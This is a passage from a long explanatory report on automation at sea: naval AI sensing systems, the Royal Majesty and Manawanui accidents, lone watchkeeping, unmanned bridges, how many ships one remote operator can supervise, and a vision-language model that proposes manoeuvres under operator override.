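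Such a check takes time. A real cruise missile travelling at 480 knots covers four nautical miles in 30 seconds, so a crew that checks too late might lose its chance to fire. Crews can reduce this risk by starting the check when the contact first appears as unknown, and by practising it together. The *Gettysburg* crew had had little opportunity to practise it with the carrier's airmen.

### Sharing information in a submarine control room

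The crew in a submarine's control room have more time for most contacts, but they depend on passing information correctly from one person to another. Michailovs and colleagues in Australia tested whether the consoles could pass on some of that information. In their simulator, two sonar operators detected and classified contacts; one operator used the optronic mast; two analysts worked out range, course and speed; and a track manager set priorities and checked the quality of the tactical picture.

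The teams used one of two console layouts. With low integration, as in many current submarines, each console showed mainly what its own sensor or operator had produced. A target motion analyst who wanted the sonar operator's classification or speed estimate had to ask for it. With high integration, this information appeared on every console where it was useful. The machine passed information between people automatically but made no additional decisions about what a contact was.

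The researchers had reason to expect that operators would spend less time asking for information and waiting for it, but also that the extra information might distract or overload them. Less talking aloud could also give others in the room fewer chances to hear about an important contact or notice a contradiction.

In their first study, 16 teams of six novices each spent a nine-hour day on the experiment, and one team of six experts from an Australian naval base spent six hours. The researchers measured workload, tested awareness with SPAM questions and calculated the error in the team's picture of the surroundings. This score combined the position error of every contact over time with a penalty for late solutions, and gave more weight to contacts that mattered more. The weight was a product:

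contact's weight = class × range × course × behaviour

A warship scored 3 for class, a fishing vessel 2 and a merchant ship 1. A contact closer than 5,000 yards scored 3 for range, and one beyond 10,000 yards scored 1. If course and behaviour were the same, an error in the position of a nearby warship therefore counted nine times as much as the same error for a distant merchant ship. This measure suits a submarine better than a simple average, which could give a team a good score for placing a dozen harmless ships accurately even if it lost track of the one that could hit the submarine.

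High integration helped the teams keep their awareness and build a more accurate picture with less mental effort. The second study used 16 teams of five novices, a heavier task and modified layouts, and added an objective workload test that measured how people responded to a signal during the task. High integration again improved awareness, and participants again rated the system as less demanding to use. Only some of the improvements in team performance reappeared, and the other benefits in rated workload did not. Because the designs differed between the studies, the researchers could not tell whether the earlier results were due to chance or the new layouts were worse.

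The benefit to awareness is therefore the more reliable finding. The evidence for it comes from novices, since a single expert team cannot show how experts in general would respond. In the track management experiments, by contrast, students lost awareness when a computer analysed contacts for them. Consoles that pass on a colleague's work still leave each operator with a job to do, which may be why awareness did not decline.

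Sharing also spreads mistakes faster. If a sonar operator mislabels a vessel, as in the *Karen* case, an integrated system puts that label on the analysts' screens immediately. The F-14 label on *Vincennes* had authority because everyone could see it and few people knew where it came from. A control room could lower this risk and keep most of the benefit of sharing by showing who made each classification, when, and from what evidence. An analyst who sees that one operator classified a vessel as a merchant ship from sound alone can also try assuming a fishing vessel's speed.

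### AI sensing in 2026

The US Navy is now adding machine learning at the early stages, where Aegis was already strong, and at classification, which the 1988 report left to people. Three systems show how far this has gone:

| System | What the software does | What people still decide | Public performance data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SensorMAX sonar software, on trial | Analyses underwater sound and helps identify targets | What the contact is and how to respond | Retraining takes minutes; no hit or false-alarm rates |
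| Intelligent Perception System, ordered for five destroyers | Detects, tracks and classifies vessels, predicts their movement and raises alerts | Whether an alert is right and whether to manoeuvre | None |
| Automated Sensor Operator, for aircraft and drones | Controls the camera, searches the images and raises alerts | What an object means and what to do about it | None |

The US Navy tried SensorMAX, made by Lockheed Martin, during the RIMPAC exercise off Hawaii in July 2026. Helicopters dropped sonobuoys (floating listening devices), and the software used their data to help crews identify targets (Peck, 2026, *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*). Operators on the ground retrained the models on new sounds and sent the results to the helicopter and the fleet by encrypted data link.

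Fast retraining is useful because sonar classifiers often do badly on an unfamiliar seabed or in new waters. But testing a classifier takes longer than retraining it. If a new version raises no false alarms on a sample of harmless sounds, testers can be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3 divided by the sample size. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 harmless sounds with no false alarms. An exercise can show that the Navy can update a model in minutes, but the crew also needs to know how much testing the update has had.

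The destroyers' system comes from Applied Intuition, which has a production contract. Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026) describes software that uses ordinary and infrared cameras to detect and classify vessels. The software marks them on the image and warns the bridge when one is on a dangerous course. The combat information centre receives the same classifications and predicted movements.

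Cameras could provide a separate check on radar and AIS, but only if people can tell which sensor produced a track. If the software merges camera, radar and AIS data into one symbol, an officer who sees that symbol on two screens may think two sources agree. The company says its earlier prototype collected thousands of hours of training data, but that figure does not measure how many vessels the finished system misses.

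Overwatch Imaging's Automated Sensor Operator takes over more of a single crew member's work. In *Overwatch Imaging's ASO Software Integrates AI with Sensors*, Burgess (2026) interviewed the company's founder, Greg Davis, who described a small computer placed between the sensor and the operator's workstation. It controls the camera, conducts the search and alerts the crew when it finds something. Davis said that it is compatible with sensors on the Navy's Seahawk helicopters and Poseidon patrol aircraft, but this does not establish that those aircraft carry it in service.

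Davis argues for automated detection on the grounds that the Navy collects far more data than people can look at, and sometimes doesn't collect data because it knows nobody will look. If nobody would otherwise be watching, even a mediocre detector is an improvement. On an aircraft where an operator would otherwise search by hand, the detector has to be compared with that operator. The software controls where the camera points, so if it never points the camera at an object, the crew gets no alert and no image to check. Its misses are therefore even harder to notice than those of a system whose displays the operator can see.

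A navy could obtain the missing data without revealing much. It could place known boats or recorded submarine sounds in an exercise area, have some crews search with the software and others without it, and count each group's correct detections and false alarms. It could keep the exact results secret, as the researchers who tested cues on sonar images did, and still publish whether crews did better with the software.

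### What a ship's second in command needs from AI

Suppliers mostly describe what their software can detect. In *Future Tech*, a collection from the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC), John Babick writes from the perspective of a destroyer's executive officer, the second in command. He asks whether the software will work when the satellite link fails, whether sailors will trust it enough to use it while still thinking for themselves, and whether losing it in battle would leave the crew unprepared.

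Babick's minimum requirement is that the software run on the ship's own hardware. Bandwidth is limited even in peacetime, an enemy may jam the link, and a ship that transmits can reveal its position. The destroyers' camera system appears to meet this requirement, since it relies on onboard computing and uses the satellite link for updates and data sharing. The SensorMAX trial depended more on communications, because people on the ground retrained the model and sent it back to the helicopter. If the helicopter lost the link, it would presumably have to keep using the last version it had received.

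Babick also wants AI to have clear limits and to show the reasons for its recommendations and its confidence in them. These demands are sensible, but in the transparency experiments, explanations improved navigators' understanding without reliably helping students reject wrong advice. A tired watchkeeper working six hours on and six off, a schedule Babick describes as common, may check an explanation even less carefully than a student in a laboratory.

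Babick first discusses uses more modest than classifying contacts: finding patterns in maintenance records, summarising logs and bringing up approved procedures in an emergency. People can usually check the output of such tools against the original records, and they have more time to do so than they would with an incoming missile. A crew could reasonably use these tools to learn how a system fails before relying on a similar one to identify contacts.

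According to Eyer's account of *Gettysburg*, the Navy delivers combat software with known faults it has judged acceptable, and does not tell the ship what they are. Over-the-air updates make this riskier because the faults can change during a deployment. This suggests that each new version should come with a short list of the conditions in which it has failed or has not been tested, and that each watch should pass the list to the next, along with any faults it has found.

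## What happened as look-out and navigation were automated on ships' bridges?

A merchant ship's bridge often has only one officer on it, and its equipment has been added by owners piece by piece over several decades. The ship has no combat information centre whose watch could hand over a list of software faults.

The officer's basic duty has stayed the same. Rule 5 of the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out at all times by sight and hearing, and by all available means that suit the conditions, to allow a full appraisal of the situation and the risk of collision. Radar and AIS count as available means, so an officer must use them when needed, but they do not replace sight and hearing.

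| Part of the work | Equipment that took it over | Stage of automation | What the officer still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plotting how a contact moves | Automatic radar plotting aid, which works out course, speed and closest approach | Analysis | Notice what the radar misses |
| Finding out what a contact is | AIS | Acquisition | Find vessels that do not transmit, and doubt false reports |
| Fixing the ship's own position | Electronic chart with satellite positions | Acquisition and analysis | Check the position against another source |
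| Making sure the officer is awake | Watch alarm | None of the four | Everything else |

The watch alarm monitors the officer rather than the sea. The officer has to press a button at a set interval of 3 to 12 minutes. If nobody presses it, a light flashes, then an alarm sounds on the bridge, then another sounds where a second officer or the master can hear it. An officer who is awake but looking at a phone can still press the button on time, so the alarm doesn't ensure that anyone is keeping a look-out.

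As the equipment improved, owners and classification societies looked for ways to run the bridge with fewer people. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes a German research programme that put a prototype ship with an integrated bridge into service in 1985, so that one person could keep the watch at any hour. Ding, Han and Zhang report in *Impact of Automation to Maritime Technology* that automation helped cut some crews from 30 or 40 people to between 15 and 21.

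### Royal Majesty: 33 hours on an estimated position

The passenger ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. Half an hour later, the navigator compared the ship's position from GPS, which uses satellites, with its position from Loran-C, which uses radio stations on land. The two were within about a mile of each other. The autopilot was following a programmed track and using the GPS position to correct for wind and current.

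At 12:52 the GPS antenna cable separated at its connection. The signal returned briefly, then was lost permanently at about 13:11. The receiver automatically switched to dead reckoning, starting from the last known position and estimating each new one from the ship's heading and speed. These estimates didn't account for the east-northeasterly wind, which was slowly pushing the ship sideways towards the shoals off Nantucket Island.

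The receiver signalled the change with one second of chirps like a wristwatch's, and it displayed the letters "DR" and "SOL" for the rest of the voyage. Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) point out in *On Your Watch* that these letters were about a sixth the size of the position figures, on a small screen behind a curtain at the back of the bridge. The officers went there to copy down a position, and the screen still displayed one.

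The autopilot did not detect the change either. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's program did not read the marker. Another company had built the autopilot, and its designers expected a receiver without a satellite signal to send blank data or stop sending. The receiver also had a switch for an external alarm, but nobody had connected one.

The remaining safeguard was an alarm that sounded if the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. But both estimates now came from the same gyrocompass and speed log, so they agreed until the ship reached the shoal. The ship ended up about 17 miles off its track after 33.5 hours, an average drift of half a knot. At that rate, a comparison with the ship's true position would have set off the alarm in about 13 minutes. Loran-C was not accurate enough near Bermuda for a 200-metre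 limit, but with a one-mile limit it would have exposed the drift in about two hours.

The officers had several other ways to check their position:

| Check | Where its evidence came from | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly positions on the paper chart | GPS receiver | They put the ship on its track every hour |
| Map on the radar display | GPS receiver | It showed the ship within 200 metres of its track |
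| Loran-C | Radio stations on land | It was probably right throughout, but nobody compared it properly |
| Depth alarm | Echo sounder | Its limit was 0 metres instead of the usual 3 |
| Buoys | Radar and eyesight | An officer mistook one buoy for another and nobody saw the next |
| Look-outs | Eyesight | They reported strange lights and discoloured water |

The positions on the paper chart and the radar map both came from the receiver, so they contained the same error. The master had ordered hourly plotting as a check, but it took up the officers' effort and could not reveal the error.

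The chief officer testified to comparing GPS with Loran-C at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and finding a difference of about a mile. If the drift had been steady, the ship would have been about 14 miles off by then, so the comparison cannot have been careful. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two receivers.

At about 18:45, the chief officer saw a radar echo where the map showed the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The echo probably came from a different buoy, which marked a wreck some 15 miles away. Glare from the setting sun hid the buoy from view. The chief officer told the master that the ship had passed the entrance buoy, but didn't mention that nobody had seen it. Lützhöft and Dekker think he probably believed the echo was an independent check. The echo didn't depend on GPS, but he identified it using a mark on the map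 that came from GPS.

The second officer took over at 20:00 and soon reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to 6, which kept Nantucket off the screen. The look-outs reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on the island's radio towers and are not normally visible from the traffic lanes. The next buoy never appeared, but the second officer told the master twice that it had. He later explained that the GPS had shown the ship on track. A look-out then reported blue and white water ahead, and the ship ran aground at 22:25. Nobody was hurt, and damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

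The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, the company's training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on the warnings. None of the officers had served on a ship with an integrated bridge before, and they had learned to use this one on the job. Lützhöft and Dekker object that people recognize a cue as a warning only if they already suspect a problem. GPS faults on this ship had previously made the radar map jump and set off the position alarm, so the crew had learned to take a steady map as a sign that the map was correct.

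This explains well why three officers overlooked two letters for a day and a half, but it is less convincing about the second buoy. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that, to the second officer, reporting the buoy may have meant only reporting the position where it should have been. But the master had asked whether anyone had seen it, and an honest "no" would have been the only evidence in that conversation that did not come from the receiver.

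The machine failed at information acquisition, and the automatic steering used the faulty information to steer the ship towards the shoal. The look-outs acquired their information correctly, but at the analysis stage an officer discounted their reports after weighing them against a detailed and convincing map.

### Manawanui: three minutes with the wrong steering mode

The New Zealand survey ship HMNZS *Manawanui* was mapping the seabed beside a reef in Samoa on 5 October 2024. Its crew knew where the reef was but were unaware that the autopilot was still steering.

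The ship had two thrusters, propellers that swivel to steer as well as push. New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* reconstructed the last minutes from the voyage recorder:

- **18:11:13** The ship turned to a heading of 340 degrees, towards land.
- **18:13:08** By about this time, the autopilot was on.
- **18:13:36** The officer of the watch and the supervisor were discussing drills for machinery breakdowns.
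- **18:14:47** The officer tried to turn to starboard. The thrusters did not follow.
- **18:15:20** An alarm on the electronic chart began to sound. Nobody on the recording remarked on it.
- **18:16:43** The officer ordered the thrusters astern and raised the power to 80%.
- **18:17:00** Power reached 100%, with the thrusters still pushing the ship ahead.
- **18:17:59** The ship hit the reef at about 10.7 knots.
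- **18:27:40** Somebody switched off the autopilot and the controls worked again.

At 18:15 the ship was about half a mile from the reef and moving at about 6 knots, so the crew would have had five minutes before reaching it. The extra power was meant to stop the ship but cut this to three minutes. Everyone on board got off, and the ship caught fire and sank.

The Court found no evidence of a steering or control failure. The officer believed that the thrusters had failed, but even then the correct first action was to take the ship out of autopilot. The officer had the navy's qualification for this ship, but the supervisor and the captain did not, so the people best placed to catch the mistake knew less about the equipment than the officer did. The Court also listed twelve contributing factors, including poor planning, haste and inadequate supervision.

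This accident concerns action implementation, so better radar or a sharper look-out would have made no difference. The officers on *Manawanui* thought a working machine had broken, whereas those on *Royal Majesty* trusted one that had failed. The remedy also differs. A steering control that switches off the autopilot whenever somebody moves it would have prevented the mistake on *Manawanui*, but an accidental knock could then leave a ship with nobody steering it.

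### Solong and the lone watchkeeper

On 10 March 2025 the container ship *Solong* hit the *Stena Immaculate*, a tanker at anchor off the Humber estuary in England, killing one of *Solong*'s crew. IIMS's *MAIB publishes interim report on North Sea collision* gives the facts established by the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB). *Solong* had been on almost the same heading since about 01:30. The master took over as sole watchkeeper at 07:00, and the ship hit the tanker at 09:47 at about 16 knots. Visibility in the area varied between 0.25 and 2 miles, and neither ship had a dedicated look-out on the bridge.

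The master, relying on sight alone, would have had between one and seven and a half minutes to see the tanker and avoid it. Radar can show a large anchored ship much earlier, but somebody has to look at the screen or respond to its alarm. The Maritime Executive's *UK Reports Says Neither Ship Had Lookouts Despite Patchy Visibility* notes that the rules require a look-out at night and in fog, and that MAIB had criticised breaches of this requirement in earlier collisions.

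Investigators had not settled the causes when they published the interim report, so it would be premature to blame any instrument. The accident concerns acquisition and analysis, and only one person was on *Solong*'s bridge to do both. A second person could have looked out of the window while the master dealt with something else, and could have noticed if the master was doing nothing.

### When the safeguard is switched off

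A watch alarm can alert others when the officer on watch stops responding, but only if it is on. Ten weeks after the *Solong* collision, the container ship *NCL Salten* ran ashore in a Norwegian fjord and stopped a few metres from a house. Schuler (2025), in *Second Officer Charged in Containership's Grounding Near Norwegian Home*, reports that the second officer admitted falling asleep alone on watch while the ship was travelling at about 16 knots. The officer said no alarm had sounded. An official inspection confirmed that the watch alarm had been off, according to The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025).

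Even a working alarm might have come too late in a fjord. A ship at 16 knots covers 0.8 nautical miles in 3 minutes and 3.2 in 12, so an alarm interval that suits the open sea can be longer than the time it takes to reach the next bend.

An officer can also be left alone on the bridge even when the ship has a look-out. In October 2024, the chief officer of the cargo ship *Kairit* sent the seaman on watch to make a routine safety check, then fell asleep in a chair while the ship was in a traffic lane near Denmark. The Marine Safety Investigation Unit's *MV Kairit Final Safety Investigation Report* (2025) classes the result as a near-grounding. Small cargo ships may have no watch alarm. After a skipper fell asleep and the *Nora Victoria* sank in 2014, Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on marine accident with Nora Victoria* (2015) recommended a similar safeguard for cargo ships under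 150 gross tonnage, which were not required to have one.

MAIB wrote in its July 2025 annual report that "humans do not make good monitors" and that watchkeepers are often reluctant to use alert functions, according to Marina Civil's *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist*. This reluctance is often understandable. *Royal Majesty*'s crew normally set the depth alarm to zero in harbour because it would otherwise have sounded constantly. But they mistakenly left it at zero at sea, where a suitable setting could have warned them perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding. A designer could prevent this by making the alarm return to its sea setting when the ship leaves port.

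### Track pilots on Dutch rivers

Skippers of inland vessels increasingly use a track pilot, which steers the vessel along a line the skipper sets in advance. After a simulator study in 2022 pointed to risks, Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch waterways agency, asked the research institute MARIN for guidelines on designing and using these systems. The result is Rijkswaterstaat's *Rapport Best practices trackpilots* (2024).

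MARIN's researchers reviewed earlier studies, broke the skipper's job down into tasks, went on board and interviewed skippers. Manufacturers, interest groups and an insurer commented on the work. The researchers found that a track pilot can hold a line more precisely than a person, and some skippers said they could recognise a vessel using one by its steady course. A track pilot also helps skippers stay alert, because they can get up and walk around the wheelhouse, and some of them sail for up to 14 hours a day.

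Because the steering is automatic, the skipper's job becomes supervision. MARIN grouped the risks by whether they arise in installing and adjusting the system, planning the voyage, or operating the system in normal and emergency conditions. The operating risks include misdirected attention, poor warnings, unsuitable controls, too little training and a gradual loss of engagement or skill. Much the same problems appeared on *Royal Majesty* and *Manawanui*, but there is less room for error near a bank. At 15 kilometres an hour, a vessel reaches a bank 200 metres ahead in 48 seconds.

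Like a ship's autopilot, a basic track pilot automates only action implementation. Some manufacturers have added collision warnings, which automate part of the analysis. MARIN's observations on board suggested that these warnings can help skippers but may also make navigation less safe. The study provides a useful list of things to design for, but it does not compare accidents with and without track pilots, so it cannot show whether the steadier steering outweighs the added risks.

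### Cameras as look-outs

Camera-based look-out systems automate the look-out by sight that Rule 5 requires and that older equipment left to people. Like the US destroyers' system, they use ordinary and infrared cameras. Software trained on labelled images searches each frame for objects, follows them from one frame to the next, and compares them with radar and AIS data. The cameras do not pick up sound, so they cannot replace look-out by hearing.

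How far such a system can see depends on how many pixels an object fills. Suppose a camera covers 60 degrees with 3,840 pixels, or 64 pixels per degree. For a small angle:

pixels across = 64 × 57.3 × object's width ÷ distance

A life raft 4 metres across is about eight pixels wide at one nautical mile (1,852 metres) and 16 at half a mile. A ship 300 metres long, seen from the side, is about 59 pixels wide at 10 miles. The system is therefore likely to be best at finding large ships, which radar and AIS already show, and worst at finding the small objects for which a look-out is most needed. Rain, spray, waves and low sun make small objects even harder to find.

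### A bridge with nobody on it

In June 2026 four companies agreed to study an ore carrier whose bridge could be empty for part of an ocean crossing (MarineLink, *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge*, 2026). They are the shipowner Polaris Shipping, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, its navigation company Avikus and the classification society ABS. The crew would stay on board and leave the bridge only under defined low-risk conditions, such as an open-ocean passage. The partners expect this to be the first kind of autonomous shipping to enter the market under the IMO's new MASS Code.

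Engine rooms went through a similar change earlier. On many ships, engineers now work there by day and stay on call at night. Ding and colleagues cite a captain who found that an unattended engine room greatly increased the stress of a voyage. A missed vessel ahead may leave no time to react, though, whereas an engine failure in mid-ocean often leaves time for repairs.

The project is a concept study, and the announcement gives no detection ranges, rules for calling the officer or time limits. Polaris is to supply data from its ships, including how quickly crews respond, and the partners will use these to decide where the boundary lies. The basic calculation is simple:

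time left to act = detection distance ÷ closing speed − time for the officer to take over

The table uses invented distances and assumes that the ore carrier travels at 14 knots. The officer needs ten minutes to wake, reach the bridge and understand the situation.

| Contact | Detection distance | Closing speed | Time until they meet | Time left to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large ship approaching head-on at 16 knots, on radar and AIS | 12 miles | 30 knots | 24 minutes | 14 minutes |
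| Stopped fishing vessel, on radar only | 5 miles | 14 knots | 21 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Life raft, on camera only | 1 mile | 14 knots | 4 minutes | None |

Calling the officer could work for the large ship and probably for the fishing vessel, but for the raft the officer would arrive about six minutes too late. If the officer needed ten minutes to take over and the ship another ten to manoeuvre, the camera would have to detect the raft 4.7 miles away, where it fills fewer than two pixels of the image. Either the machine would therefore have to avoid small objects by itself, with high automation at all four stages, or the partners would have to accept that the ship will sometimes hit such objects.

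The rule for when the system calls the officer also needs to limit false alarms. A system that mistakes a wave for a boat once an hour would wake the officer eight times in an eight-hour night, and the crews MAIB described would soon try to turn it off. Raising the threshold would let the officer sleep, but the system would miss more rafts, and an officer in a cabin cannot spot them.

The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* reports that Avikus's navigation support system has type approval from DNV, meaning it meets a set of technical requirements, and is standard equipment on new HD Hyundai ships. The article gives no independent figures for how often the system detects each kind of object at each distance, in daylight, darkness and bad weather, or for how many false calls it makes per night. A shipowner would also need these figures to judge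 whether the bridge can be left unmanned.

The conditions for leaving the bridge need to be checked as carefully as the detection of contacts. A computer that allows an empty bridge only in open ocean must correctly determine that the ship is there. *Royal Majesty*'s displays showed the ship on its track when it was 17 miles off it, among the shoals. Permission to leave the bridge should therefore depend on at least two sources of position that do not share a receiver, and on the depth of water under the keel.

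## Can one operator ashore watch several ships?

A remote operations centre is a place away from the ship from which people can run some or all of its functions. An operator there, unlike the officer asleep in a cabin on the ore carrier, cannot go to one of the ship's windows and look out. Shipowners are interested because such an operator might look after several ships. In Krogness's *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, Håvard Nordahl of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF Ocean argues that ships need to become more independent so that one crew can oversee several of them.

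### What the operator sees and does

*Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) divides a control station into a data link with the ship, an interface of screens, sounds and controls, and the operator. The ship sends its own data and its software's picture of the surroundings, and the operator's commands travel back over the same link. One hazard the paper describes is a screen that does not warn clearly enough that its information is out of date. If the link freezes for 30 seconds while the ship and a trawler approach each other at a closing speed of 20 knots, the trawler ends up about 300 metres closer than the screen shows.

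Even one ship produces more information than an operator can easily take in. *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* (Arholm, 2019) cites interviews with six bridge officers that produced a list of 165 pieces of information an operator ashore might need. In *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks*, six people monitored simulated uncrewed cargo ships from a station built on an ordinary bridge system. The limits of their own perception were among the main difficulties, so copying a ship's bridge does not solve the problem.

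ISO/TS 23860, an international vocabulary for autonomous ships, distinguishes four modes of operation, which Neurohr and colleagues explain:

- **Strategic control:** The operator gives instructions to a whole fleet, such as how to save fuel in certain conditions.
- **Tactical control:** The operator influences one ship's automation, for example by changing its route or speed, while the automation still runs the ship.
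- **Direct control:** The operator overrides the automation and works the ship's functions remotely, for example in a lock or at a difficult berth.
- **Monitoring:** The operator watches the ship, its automation and its surroundings for anything abnormal.

The number of ships one person can handle depends on the mode. An operator can change the fuel strategy of twenty ships with a single message, but an operator steering one ship into a berth cannot attend to another. Monitoring can also be active or passive, as in the RBAT method. Zhang and colleagues describe passive operators who stand by until the system signals that it needs help, and a passive operator can be responsible for more ships than one who monitors actively.

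### From the alert to the first command

Suppose a cargo ship under automatic control is approaching a harbour at 12 knots, and its software cannot make sense of a trawler's lights. A takeover might go as follows, with invented times:

- **0 seconds:** The software detects that it is outside the conditions it was designed for, alerts the centre and starts a fallback action, such as slowing down.
- **10 seconds:** The operator stops working on another ship and finds out which one raised the alert.
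- **20 seconds:** The screens show the full picture for that ship.
- **20 to 110 seconds:** The operator works out where the ship is, what surrounds it, what the automation is doing and which of them has control.
- **120 seconds:** The operator either changes the ship's route through the automation (tactical control) or takes over the steering (direct control).

A ship that kept its speed would cover 0.4 nautical miles in those two minutes and then need more time to turn. The operator spends most of the delay understanding the situation, so a faster data link would hardly shorten it.

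The available evidence supports allowing an operator minutes to take control of a large ship. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites first experiments with highly automated inland vessels, which suggest that takeover takes more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. For ocean-going merchant ships, *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues) relied on expert opinion. According to Christensen and colleagues, the experts' estimates were in the order of minutes and varied widely. The estimates included the time to walk to the controls, which an operator already at a desk would save, though that operator may have been thinking about a different ship.

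These times are measured from an alert. Arholm describes a small study by Pazouki and colleagues in which the automation failed without an alarm. Only one of the participants without specific training noticed the failure.

### The fan-out estimate

Researchers who study how one person controls several robots use an estimate called fan-out. For ships it is:

ships per operator = (time a ship can run alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

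Suppose each ship can run alone for 12 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of the operator's time. While one ship runs alone, the operator can attend to 12 ÷ 4 = 3 others, so one operator can handle four ships in all. The operator helps ship A until minute 4, B until minute 8, C until minute 12 and D until minute 16, when A needs help again.

If each intervention also involves two minutes of waiting while the operator notices the alert and works out what is happening, it takes 6 minutes instead of 4:

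(12 ÷ 6) + 1 = 3

Two minutes of catching up therefore reduces the number of ships the centre can handle by a quarter. Both figures are upper limits, because with that many ships the operator would be busy for every minute of the watch.

The formula also leaves out monitoring. In mid-ocean, a ship might run alone for two hours and then need four minutes of the operator's attention, which gives 31 ships per operator. But if the operator also checks each ship for one minute in every ten, to catch what the software has missed, ten ships take up the whole watch. As automation improves, the limit depends more on how much checking the centre requires.

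The best-known figure for cargo ships, six per operator, comes from MUNIN, a European research project on uncrewed ships. In the plan Arholm describes, the operator would spend five minutes actively monitoring each ship in turn, then 30 minutes passively monitoring all six. Each ship would therefore go 55 minutes between close looks, long enough to travel 11 miles at 12 knots. Arholm found no explanation of how the project arrived at six or tested it, and the project marked the results as inconclusive.

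### Why fog breaks the estimate

The schedule for four ships works only because they need help one after another. If each ship needs help for a quarter of the time, at random and independently of the others, the chance that at least two need it at once is:

1 − 0.75⁴ − (4 × 0.25 × 0.75³) = 26%

Fog makes this much worse because it affects all the ships in an area together. Each ship meets more situations that its software cannot handle, so the time it can run alone might fall from 12 minutes to 3. With six-minute interventions, the estimate drops from three ships to 1.5, or one in practice, but the operator still has three. If all three raise an alert when the fog comes down, the last waits 12 minutes before the operator starts on it, and at 12 knots it would cover 2.4 miles in that time. Dense traffic at the entrance to a strait could have the same effect on ships travelling close together.

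Averages from good weather therefore give the wrong number of ships per operator. A centre should work out how many ships one operator can handle during the worst hour it plans to operate in, or make sure that ships can stop safely and wait.

Krogness reports that when several ships have problems at once, the plan is to transfer responsibility to another remote crew. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote operation for road vehicles, quotes the question this raises: how many additional operators does a centre need when one vehicle takes up all of an operator's attention? If an operator with four ships has to steer one, colleagues must take over the other three. They can manage this if the problem is a broken sensor on one ship, but in fog along a whole coast they have their own alerts to deal with and would be taking over ships they have not been following.

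### One vessel or three

The most direct test of the question is a simulator experiment at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, asked 32 people to supervise autonomous vessels from a control centre on land. Veitch (2023), in *Dataset for*, the same study, describes the vessels as ferries and the participants as expert navigators and video game players. The experiment varied five things:

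| Factor | Settings | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Number of vessels | One or three | Worse with three |
| Time available to act | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse with 20 |
| Decision support system | Present or absent | Worse without it |
| Passive monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Minor, although it affected boredom |
| Background | Navigator or gamer | Neither group did better overall |

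Each operator dealt with two critical events. In the first, the automation detected the problem and handed over control. In the second, the operator had to detect the problem and take over unprompted.

Each person handled only two events, one after the other, so ships queueing for help can hardly explain why three vessels were harder than one. More likely, people had to divide their attention and then work out what was happening on the right vessel. If so, fan-out is too optimistic for another reason, which is that adding ships slows each intervention. For example, if an intervention takes 6 minutes with one ship but 8 with three, the estimate falls from 3 ships to 2.5.

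An operator watching several ships may also confuse them. Man and Persson cite research on "carryover effects", in which an operator attributes information about one vessel to another. For example, an operator who has just checked that one ship has clear water to starboard might turn a different ship to starboard.

Five factors with two settings each make 32 combinations, and there were 32 participants. If each person had a different combination, every comparison in the table is between two groups of 16. That is enough to detect a large effect but not to say much about combinations of factors. An earlier version of the paper, *Human Factor Influences on Supervisory Control of Remotely Operated and Autonomous Vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and Cheng, 2023), reported that skill mattered in combination with the number of vessels and decision support, to the gamers' advantage. The published version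 concludes that neither group excelled, so this experiment gives a centre no reason to choose gamers over navigators.

Arholm's own study supports the same conclusion, but its evidence is weaker. Thirteen men with some navigation experience monitored one, three or six simulated vessels in a control centre at MARIN, in four scenarios, three of which contained incidents. Those with three or six vessels rated their situation awareness lower and their workload higher than those with one. Each group had only about four people, the interface was MARIN's first attempt, and the ratings don't measure missed contacts.

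Neither experiment rules out that one operator could supervise three vessels with a better interface or more training. But Christensen and colleagues say they know of no published demonstration that one operator can supervise several vessels reliably and with acceptable performance in realistic conditions. The case for it therefore rests on expected improvements in the technology.

### A model that chooses a manoeuvre while the operator catches up

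One such improvement would be software that keeps the ship safe between the alert and the first command. Ordinary collision-avoidance software works from the positions and movements of objects, and may not account for what the objects mean. For example, a diver's flag on a buoy looks like a small obstacle that a boat can pass closely, although there may be people in the water around it.

Christensen and colleagues propose giving this decision to a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in images and text and answers in text. Their system works in five steps after an alert:

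1. It takes one picture from a forward-facing camera, and separate software marks which parts of the picture are water.
2. It draws up to 15 short, straight paths that stay on the water with a margin, and numbers them. Option 0 is to hold position.
3. The model receives the numbered picture and returns what it sees, why it matters, what to do and the number of one option.
4. The boat follows that path at 1 knot. If the model fails to answer properly, the boat holds position.
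5. The operator can take over with a joystick at any time.

The joystick has an immediate effect even while the automation is still steering, because the boat adds half of the operator's input to its own command and then phases out its own command. The officers on *Manawanui* had no such override and thought the thrusters had failed when the autopilot was still on.

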